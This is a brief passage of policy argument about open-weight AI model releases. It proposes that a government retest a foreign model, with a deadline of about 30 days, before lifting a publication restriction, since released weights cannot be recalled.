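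A company that relaxes a closed model's safeguards by mistake can restore them. But an open-weight developer may publish the weights within minutes of a restriction ending, and after that nobody can reimpose it. A government could require a fresh test of the foreign model before lifting the restriction, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days to prevent another indefinite delay. If the deadline passed without a result, the developer could publish.
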